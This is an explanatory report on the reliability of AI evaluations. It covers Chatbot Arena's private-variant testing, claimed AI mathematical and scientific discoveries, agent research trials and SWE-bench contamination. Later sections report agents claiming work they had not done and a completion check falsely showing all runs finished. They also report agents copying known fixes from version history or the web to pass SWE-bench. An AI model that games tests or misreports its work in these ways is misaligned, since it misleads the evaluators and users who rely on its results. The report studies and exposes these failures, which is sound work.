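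LeCun's position makes his remark harder to weigh. As chief scientist, he could easily have heard what went wrong and how Zuckerberg reacted. But he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His knowledge may therefore be second-hand. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different kind of AI, and he calls language models a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. He released no documents with the interview.

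### Twenty-seven models with code names

At the end of April 2025, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which combined records of 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers. Their main accusation was that a few large companies could test many private variants (unreleased versions under code names) on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result.

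Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which sells models in competition with the companies they criticised. The other five came from Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo, MIT and the University of Washington, and had less to gain, although one also worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit with its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses Cohere's submissions and publishes the code names behind its counts, so companies could dispute their counts.

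An earlier version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised that anyone could audit the leaderboard using public data, but LMArena appeared to remove private battles from the data it released. To count the private variants, Singh and colleagues ran a program from January to March 2025 that started about 150 battles a day and asked the models, "Who are you?" Most models named their developer. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the rankings.

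Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's had names such as "goose", "kronus" and "deep-inertia". Another 16 Meta variants appeared only on the leaderboard for models that process images, bringing the company's total to 43. They found no private variants from university laboratories.

A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence. Seven of Meta's 27, named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", gave only 18 identifying answers between them, and a model that another company had built from Llama might have answered in the same way. But LMArena's published reply does not dispute the count. (In the abstract for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Singh and colleagues attribute the 27 variants to "one provider" and leave out Meta's name.)

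The count of 27 private variants doesn't show what Meta gained from testing them. Singh and colleagues could not see the variants' scores and did not establish which of them, if any, became the experimental Maverick. Meta may have published the best one, or it may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to their scores.

#### Whether LMArena had favourites

The paper described private testing as an "unstated policy" for preferred companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. LMArena had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

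The comparison with Cohere is weaker evidence than it appears, because Cohere had run no private tests on Chatbot Arena before this research. According to the paper, it submitted its variants to measure the benefit of private testing. Singh and colleagues learned of other developers' private tests only in November 2024, through their own enquiries.

LMArena's reply also contains a partial concession. It promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. The finding that some developers knew about a valuable option and others didn't therefore still holds. The paper doesn't support the stronger charge of preferential treatment, if that means LMArena turned other developers away, because it gives no example of one who asked for more tests and was refused.

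Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models. LMArena defended the practice on X, writing that if it helps developers build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing", The Decoder reported.

### What choosing the best version adds

The average benefit of entering several identical copies of a model and publishing only the highest score is easy to calculate. If the random errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, the expected gain is

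gain = σ × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 for ten draws. For larger numbers, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* offers a formula:

mₙ ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If each copy's score has a standard error of 10 points, which corresponds to about 1,200 votes per copy, the best of 27 copies will on average score about 20 points too high, or 2.00 standard errors. The best of ten will score about 15 points too high. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of battles, but scores on the leaderboard are close together. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, and they scored 17 points apart with four other models between them.

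Real private variants differ from each other, and this raises the best score further. Let the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of 20 points around the developer's average. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4

and the same multipliers apply to this larger figure. Some of the extra points reflect a version that voters really do prefer. Luck accounts for 10² / (20² + 10²), or one fifth, of the expected gain.

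| Versions tested | Expected gain, identical versions | Expected gain, differing versions | Part of the latter due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 34 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 45 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 50 points | 10 points |

Under these assumptions, most of the gain from testing 27 different versions is real. LMArena made this argument too, writing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But customers benefit only if the developer releases the version it tested, and Meta did not. Private testing is also unfair to rivals who don't know about it. A developer whose models are on average 20 points worse than a competitor's could expect to finish 25 points ahead by choosing the best of 27, if the competitor enters only one.

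#### How large the effect was

Singh and colleagues gave two different estimates of the gain, both from simulations. A summary box in their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen how much the simulated variants differed, and that the result depended on this choice and had nothing to do with actual scores on the site. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

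The two sides were much closer on the effect of luck alone. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Its multiplier, √(2 ln N), is too high when N is only 50. The more accurate multiplier of 2.25 gives about 14 points, roughly midway between the paper's figure and LMArena's.

The larger estimates require large differences between the variants. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, which seems possible. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a lot for versions of one model that a developer considers ready to test. LMArena was right to object to the 100-point estimate.

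Singh and colleagues did have one piece of real evidence that variants can differ. They entered two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on some internal benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between. Their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but if these are the usual 95% ranges, the 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so the two versions probably did differ. A single pair can't establish how much versions of other companies' models varied.

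LMArena replied that the gap between the two identical copies was normal statistical noise. That is correct and compatible with the paper's argument, which is about exploiting such noise.

LMArena also argued that the effect disappears quickly as new users vote. This is true of the part due to luck, provided that the tested model is the one released. If the first 1,200 votes put a model 20 points too high, another 1,200 should halve the error, and 10,800 new votes in total should reduce it to about 2 points. But developers announce their scores at launch, when most of the error is still there. The first score can matter a great deal because investors were using these rankings to judge where to put billions of dollars, as Willison (2025) observed in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

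### Unequal shares of the users' questions

Every battle also gives developers a real person's request and often a verdict on the answer, both of which they can use. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together had received 61.4%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which people can download under licences with some restrictions, and 8.9% went to 41 models with fully open-source licences.

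LMArena said the paper wrongly put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, when official statistics put it at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one excludes open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. Including them raises the paper's figure to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

The shares were unequal for several reasons. A developer with more variants on the site received more questions. Developers who ran their own models saw every question sent to those models, while developers whose models were hosted elsewhere could request only 20% of the data. LMArena also showed some models to users much more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues sampled, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

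That last comparison exaggerates the difference. The sample for a single day contained 100 to 200 battles, so the daily rates are rough. Taking each developer's highest rate also favours companies with many models, just as the best of 27 scores tends to be higher than a single score. But LMArena confirmed the general pattern. It wrote that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

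#### Whether the data raises scores

To measure how much Chatbot Arena data could help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Chatbot Arena data. The mixes were otherwise similar. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from a small Llama model. The copy trained without Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%.

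The paper's abstract presents this as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. This objection is sound, because even if ArenaHard's rankings closely follow those of human voters, as the paper says, the gain could differ between the two. The percentage is also large partly because the starting win rate was low, since a model that already wins half its battles can't increase its win rate by 112%.

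The experiment still supports the more modest claim that training on users' questions helps a model answer similar ones. That training did not make the model better at everything. The three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

Users also repeat questions, which makes old ones more useful to developers. Of the questions that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. So even though people write new questions for the leaderboard every day, developers can still partly prepare their models by training on old ones. It is not known whether any large developer trained its models on this data. Singh and colleagues thought it likely, given the rewards for a high ranking, but they had no access to other developers' training data.

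### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues also accused LMArena of dropping models without telling anyone. They found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, while LMArena's public list of retired models had only 47 names.

The paper repeatedly describes all 205 models as silently removed, but its own breakdown implies just under 170. It reports silent removal for 86.6% of the open-weight models and 87.8% of the open-source ones. Of the proprietary models, 80% were removed, including 30% whose removal LMArena had announced, which leaves 50% removed silently. Applied to the number of models in each group, these percentages come to about 72 open-weight, 36 open-source and 60 proprietary models. Adding the announced removals brings the total to roughly 205. Nearly two thirds of the silently removed models were open.

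Removing old models is reasonable, since each new model needs votes and the supply is limited. But it can make scores misleading, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that all battles take place under similar conditions, and Chatbot Arena's conditions changed. Questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was unusually good at Russian but was removed in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on other languages, and the scores of the models it had competed against could be misleading too.

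Singh and colleagues simulated this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. When they removed one model after half of the 2,000 battles, the final ranking changed completely. In another simulation, restricting which models could face each other made the ranking inaccurate. The simulations show how the scoring can fail, but they used invented win rates and did not identify any real model that was ranked wrongly. In its reply, LMArena did not challenge this part of the paper and agreed to explain more clearly how models leave the battles and to mark those that had left.

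### The rules in 2026

LMArena has since renamed itself Arena. Under its rules, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer may launch a model early on the site if it promises public access within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Listing a model like the experimental Maverick, which placed second, would now break these rules.

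Arena also marks a score as preliminary if the votes date from before the model's release, and removes the mark once enough new votes have come in. This goes further than LMArena's promise in April 2025, which covered only developers who had tested more than ten models in parallel. But Arena no longer says how many new votes it requires, whereas LMArena had set the number at 2,000. Arena now also publishes a list of all retired models.

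Singh and colleagues had asked for two stricter changes, a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena adopted neither. Developers may still test multiple variants, subject to the site's capacity, and Arena reports the results to them privately. They can also withdraw an unreleased model before the test ends. Only a fifth of battles have to be between two public models, so up to four-fifths could include an unreleased one.

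A private test needs at least 1,000 votes, though Arena says it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would on average score 22 points too high. Readers can see from the preliminary label that a score may change, but the rules do not require Arena or the developer to publish how many other versions they tested.

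## Claims of mathematical and scientific discovery, 2025 to 2026

LMArena could check Maverick's second place by collecting votes on the version that Meta had released, but a claimed discovery has no score to remeasure. When a developer announces that its model has proved a theorem or found an enzyme, experts must work out whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work the model did. They can look for mistakes in the proof and for earlier solutions in the literature. The model's share is harder to establish because it depends on what people told the model and what was in its training data, and usually only the developer has those records.

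### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 another mathematician, Mark Sellke, posted that GPT-5 had found answers to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Fortune (2025) reported.

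Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, publicly called the episode embarrassing.

Sellke's phrase was accurate because the website did list the problems as open, but Weil described them as unsolved. Bloom could correct him without access to GPT-5 because he knew what "open" meant on his own list. GPT-5 had still done something useful. Old solutions can sit for decades in papers that few specialists read, and a tool that finds them saves mathematicians from solving the same problem twice. But Weil had advertised this skill at searching as skill at mathematics.

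Models have since solved problems that really were open. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

An announcement like this leaves out how many other problems the model failed to solve. Epoch AI supplied such a figure in September 2026 with FrontierMath Erdős, a separate test from the ordinary FrontierMath tiers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of its 68 problems (3%) in a run with a fixed budget, though a larger budget might have raised that rate.

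### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each problem is worth seven points, so the claimed score was 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade the proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, whose solutions the Olympiad's official markers had graded.

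Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had waited to announce its result because the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad wanted AI developers to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their recognition. OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony. Hassabis's colleague Thang Luong also objected to the grading of OpenAI's model, because the official marking guidelines were not public and one point fewer would have meant a silver medal.

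Luong was right that OpenAI had no margin for error. The complaint about timing has no bearing on whether the proofs were correct, and Google DeepMind had an obvious reason to resent being second. OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians could mark them independently, but they could not test the unreleased model or see how many attempts OpenAI had discarded.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

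On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed a far bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in the equations could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

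OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down when a fluid starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth outside force. The official problem accepts an answer of this kind. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, generating roughly 130 billion tokens. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars.

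OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Institute awards it only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World.

#### What Lean can check

Mathematicians had a reason to believe the result within hours, because GPT-6 Astra had spent 17 hours rewriting the argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A Lean file states a theorem and proves it in small steps, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the file, and regardless of how many failed attempts came before it.

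Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians care about. If the author leaves out a condition or defines a term wrongly, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

Readers of OpenAI's result also needed to know whether the Lean proof matched the paper written in ordinary mathematical English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed with a school-level example how far apart the two can be. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that

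p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 and p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the file had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

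They then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that a lemma differs between the two. The lemma concerns an equation on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and limits how rough the solution can be, given how smooth the input F is. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5 and so proves a weaker statement.

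This particular mismatch looks harmless. The paper splits F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of wave k shrinks at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), up to a constant. Solving the equation can enlarge the wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to (1 + |k|)ᵐ. Multiplying the three gives

(1 + |k|)^−(m+4) × (1 + |k|) × (1 + |k|)ᵐ = (1 + |k|)^−3

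The sum of these terms over a two-dimensional grid is finite for any power above 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a slightly different argument that requires a power of 4, and therefore one more derivative. The paper's version seems right, but Lean has not checked it.

A second mismatch, which is harder to dismiss, is in the formula that limits the effect of pressure. The paper's formula depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean version includes an additional one and comes from a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues found no simple way to derive the paper's formula from the Lean version.

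The critics don't say that the written proof is wrong. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatches between the written proof and the code, but OpenAI had described the Lean files as formalisations of the results in its paper. Anyone who trusted the paper's intermediate steps because of that description was relying on a check that nobody had done.

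Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that this task is harder than some famous problems that computers cannot solve. Their theorem covers every possible text, including deliberately awkward ones. A mathematician can still check a single 166-page paper line by line, as they recommend.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting.

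#### How much of the proof was the model's

The main idea came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his former doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, who had developed a way to build a singularity by adding together an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. The method worked, but it required an outside force that was not smooth enough for the Millennium problem. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work and overcame the remaining obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

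OpenAI's staff also guided the agents. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when that problem looked promising, and used Codex, its coding tool, to pass useful ideas between groups. The process was closer to running a large research institute than to asking a chatbot a question. OpenAI disclosed all of this in the announcement.

A dispute arose over a possibility that OpenAI could not fully rule out. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof of a singularity for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours were false, but even a false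 rumour can help by making a problem seem solvable.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

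Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

The results favour OpenAI, because copying would normally produce something closer to the original. OpenAI's agents produced an Euler singularity with no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge's version uses an outside force, and OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Training could still have had a subtler influence, but outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to test for it. Neither side is neutral. OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because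 he worked for a competitor.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help it review and publish new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the statement. The group has no say over how fast OpenAI pursues further results.

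### Hundreds of manuscripts, and three more famous problems

OpenAI's next release was too large for this kind of scrutiny. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts written by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. (Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, presumably because some manuscripts belong together.) Either total therefore mixes theorems that software has checked with arguments that perhaps nobody outside OpenAI has read. Many specialists would have to spend months finding out which of the unchecked results are correct and new.

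On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast computers can solve certain problems. For the third, part of another Millennium problem, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five outside physicists assessed the result.

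Alpöge and Buckmaster answered on 20 November with a stronger Navier–Stokes claim, in which the singularity forms with no outside force at all. The same day Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. By late November 2026, outsiders had checked the Millennium claims to very different degrees:

| Claim | Lean proof | Does the Lean statement match the problem? | Written proof |
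|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force (OpenAI) | Complete | Yes, in Hansen's view | Published, but differs from the Lean proof |
| Yang–Mills, first part only (OpenAI) | Published, about 1 million lines | Yes, according to the five physicists | Not published |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 17 million lines, rechecked by outsiders | No outside confirmation reported | A four-page note |
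| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | Depends on an unreleased numerical certificate | No outside confirmation reported | Published, 79 pages |

OpenAI chose the physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof, so a sceptic might want a second opinion. But the physicists published the Lean code, so other people can repeat their work. They also acknowledged that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported. The model has not solved the second part of the problem, whose solution would tell physicists more.

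Independent mathematicians ran the Riemann proof through several different checking programs, and all of them accepted it. Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if every program had an unnoticed bug, but it would also fail if its formal statement did not match the real hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the two match. Confirming this should be far easier than reading the proof, because the hypothesis is short. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. Nobody outside the team has checked the new companion claim about Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

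Alpöge was unusually open about his role in the Riemann proof. He wrote that he had chosen the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a biological discovery can be correct while the credit for it is in doubt. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times.

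If the group is right, Claude may have received much of the answer from the people who were looking for it. The enzyme system would still be real, and Anthropic had said only that Claude "helped". But the announcement was interesting mainly as evidence of what Claude could find, which depends on what information it already had. Dated records of the group's conversations with Claude could show what they told it. Anthropic would also have to establish whether any of that information reached the model that made the discovery. Both sides want credit, so neither side's account should be enough to settle the matter.

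### Can AI agents do research by themselves?

Companies choose which discoveries to announce. Independent researchers have given AI agents research tasks and counted both successes and failures to learn how often the agents succeed.

In July 2026 Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked the papers' original authors to judge the attempts. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors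 may be harsh judges of a machine's attempt at their own project.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, led from Carnegie Mellon University. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and specified what each study would have to establish to succeed. The studies required only a computer. Nine AI systems attempted every study with no time limit, and the testers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped too early.

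None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. Only 21 passed the integrity check, which looks for unsupported claims: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. Among the 114 that failed, the most common faults were these:

- In 90 papers, the description of the work did not match the code.
- In 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.
- In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.

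In one case, the agent Claude Fable 5 made a false claim without any apparent plan to deceive. It meant to test four methods at two sizes, but its launch program included only one of the sizes. It then copied the list of experiments from that program into a second one, which checked whether everything had finished. The check reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

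The total of zero successes makes the agents look worse than they were, because a paper had to pass every item on a long list and could fail for a missing log or plan. Of the 135 papers, 128 had inadequate files or records, while 83 missed the scientists' research targets. GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the scientific conditions on four of its 15 papers. A scientist working alongside it might have turned some of those into publishable research, though the trial did not test this.

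A bigger concern is that GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and came first. Lee and colleagues had it judge each paper four times and took the majority verdict on each item, which reduces random error but would not remove a preference for its own work. Claude Opus 5 also had a part in the scoring, since it drafted the conditions before the scientists made 112 edits.

To test Astra, the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess some papers without revealing which system had written them. Astra's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had met its goal. On overall scientific quality, they matched on about two thirds of the points that Astra's conditions covered. The comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it is better at showing whether Astra misses real faults than whether it reports false ones.

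The scientists reviewed papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by Astra. Their agreement with the judge therefore supports the finding that most of the systems did badly, but gives much less support to Astra's first place.

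## Audits that found the tests themselves broken, 2025 to 2026

Programming looked like one of the easier skills to measure, because people can test whether a repaired program works by running it for a few minutes, whereas scientists can disagree about whether an AI agent's paper is good. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, became the best-known measure of programming skill.

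Each problem in SWE-bench began as an issue on GitHub, in which somebody reported a bug or asked for a change. A programmer then wrote a fix, and the project's maintainers accepted it. The model is given the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should keep passing unless the patch breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

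The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to check their own fixes and had no reason to allow for other ones, so some tests rejected good patches. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), OpenAI hired 93 developers in 2024 to filter out problems with such tests. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

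A model's score could still be too high if it found or remembered the original fix instead of working one out, or too low if its correct patches failed faulty tests.

### Looking up the answer

Git, the tool programmers use to track a project, stores every saved version. SWE-bench's designers meant to hide the versions that came after each issue, but in 2025 a researcher at Meta reported that agents were finding them. An agent could list the saved changes, pick out the one that fixed the bug and copy it. In one run on pytest, a testing tool, the model wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it would apply the same fix.

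Members of the SWE-bench team replied on Hacker News that the problem affected a small share of runs by very few agents, and that they had patched it. Another commenter pointed out that the team had done only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. The team also said that only recent models seemed to exploit the flaw, which was a bad sign for later models.

In 2026 Cursor, the company behind the AI-built browser, measured how often models retrieved known fixes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. Jain then deleted the code's version history, blocked most internet access and ran the test again.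 Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

A model that looks up a fix may have been able to solve the problem without it. Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer on about 55% of all problems (63% of 87.1%), but its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions had no other effect, it could solve unaided roughly three quarters of the problems where it had retrieved the answer.

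Cursor sells a competing model and has its own benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain recommends as an example of a test built from non-public code. But Jain also reported that the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study, which suggests that Cursor wasn't only trying to embarrass its rivals.

Testers can prevent most of this copying. Epoch AI removes the later history and blocks network access in its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Testers can't do much about issues whose text contains the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier check of 251 patches written by an agent running on GPT-4, in which 32.67% of the issues included the complete solution. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several such cases in SWE-bench Verified and called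 using the supplied solutions "arguably allowable". That seems right, since programmers get helpful bug reports too, but following one is a poor test of skill.

### Remembering the answer

Blocking the web makes no difference if the model saw the fix in training. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed changing. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 named a correct file:

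| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that do not give file locations |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench problems | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's abstract puts the highest score outside SWE-bench's projects at 53%, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

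Some of this ability is legitimate, because an experienced user of a project can often guess the faulty file from a bug report, and models learn the layout of popular projects in training. OpenAI's reviewers also chose the Verified problems partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the file easier to guess. Clear descriptions can't explain why o3 scored 10 points higher on SWE-bench problems outside the Verified set than on newer issues from the same projects. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, though the newer issues may also involve files that o3 had never seen.

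Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the official fix, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. In a third test, the same model saw only the code just before a fix and reproduced at least one piece of the fix exactly in 31.6% of the problems. That figure is harder to interpret, because a short fix can be easy to guess and Liang and colleagues did not run this test on any other benchmark.

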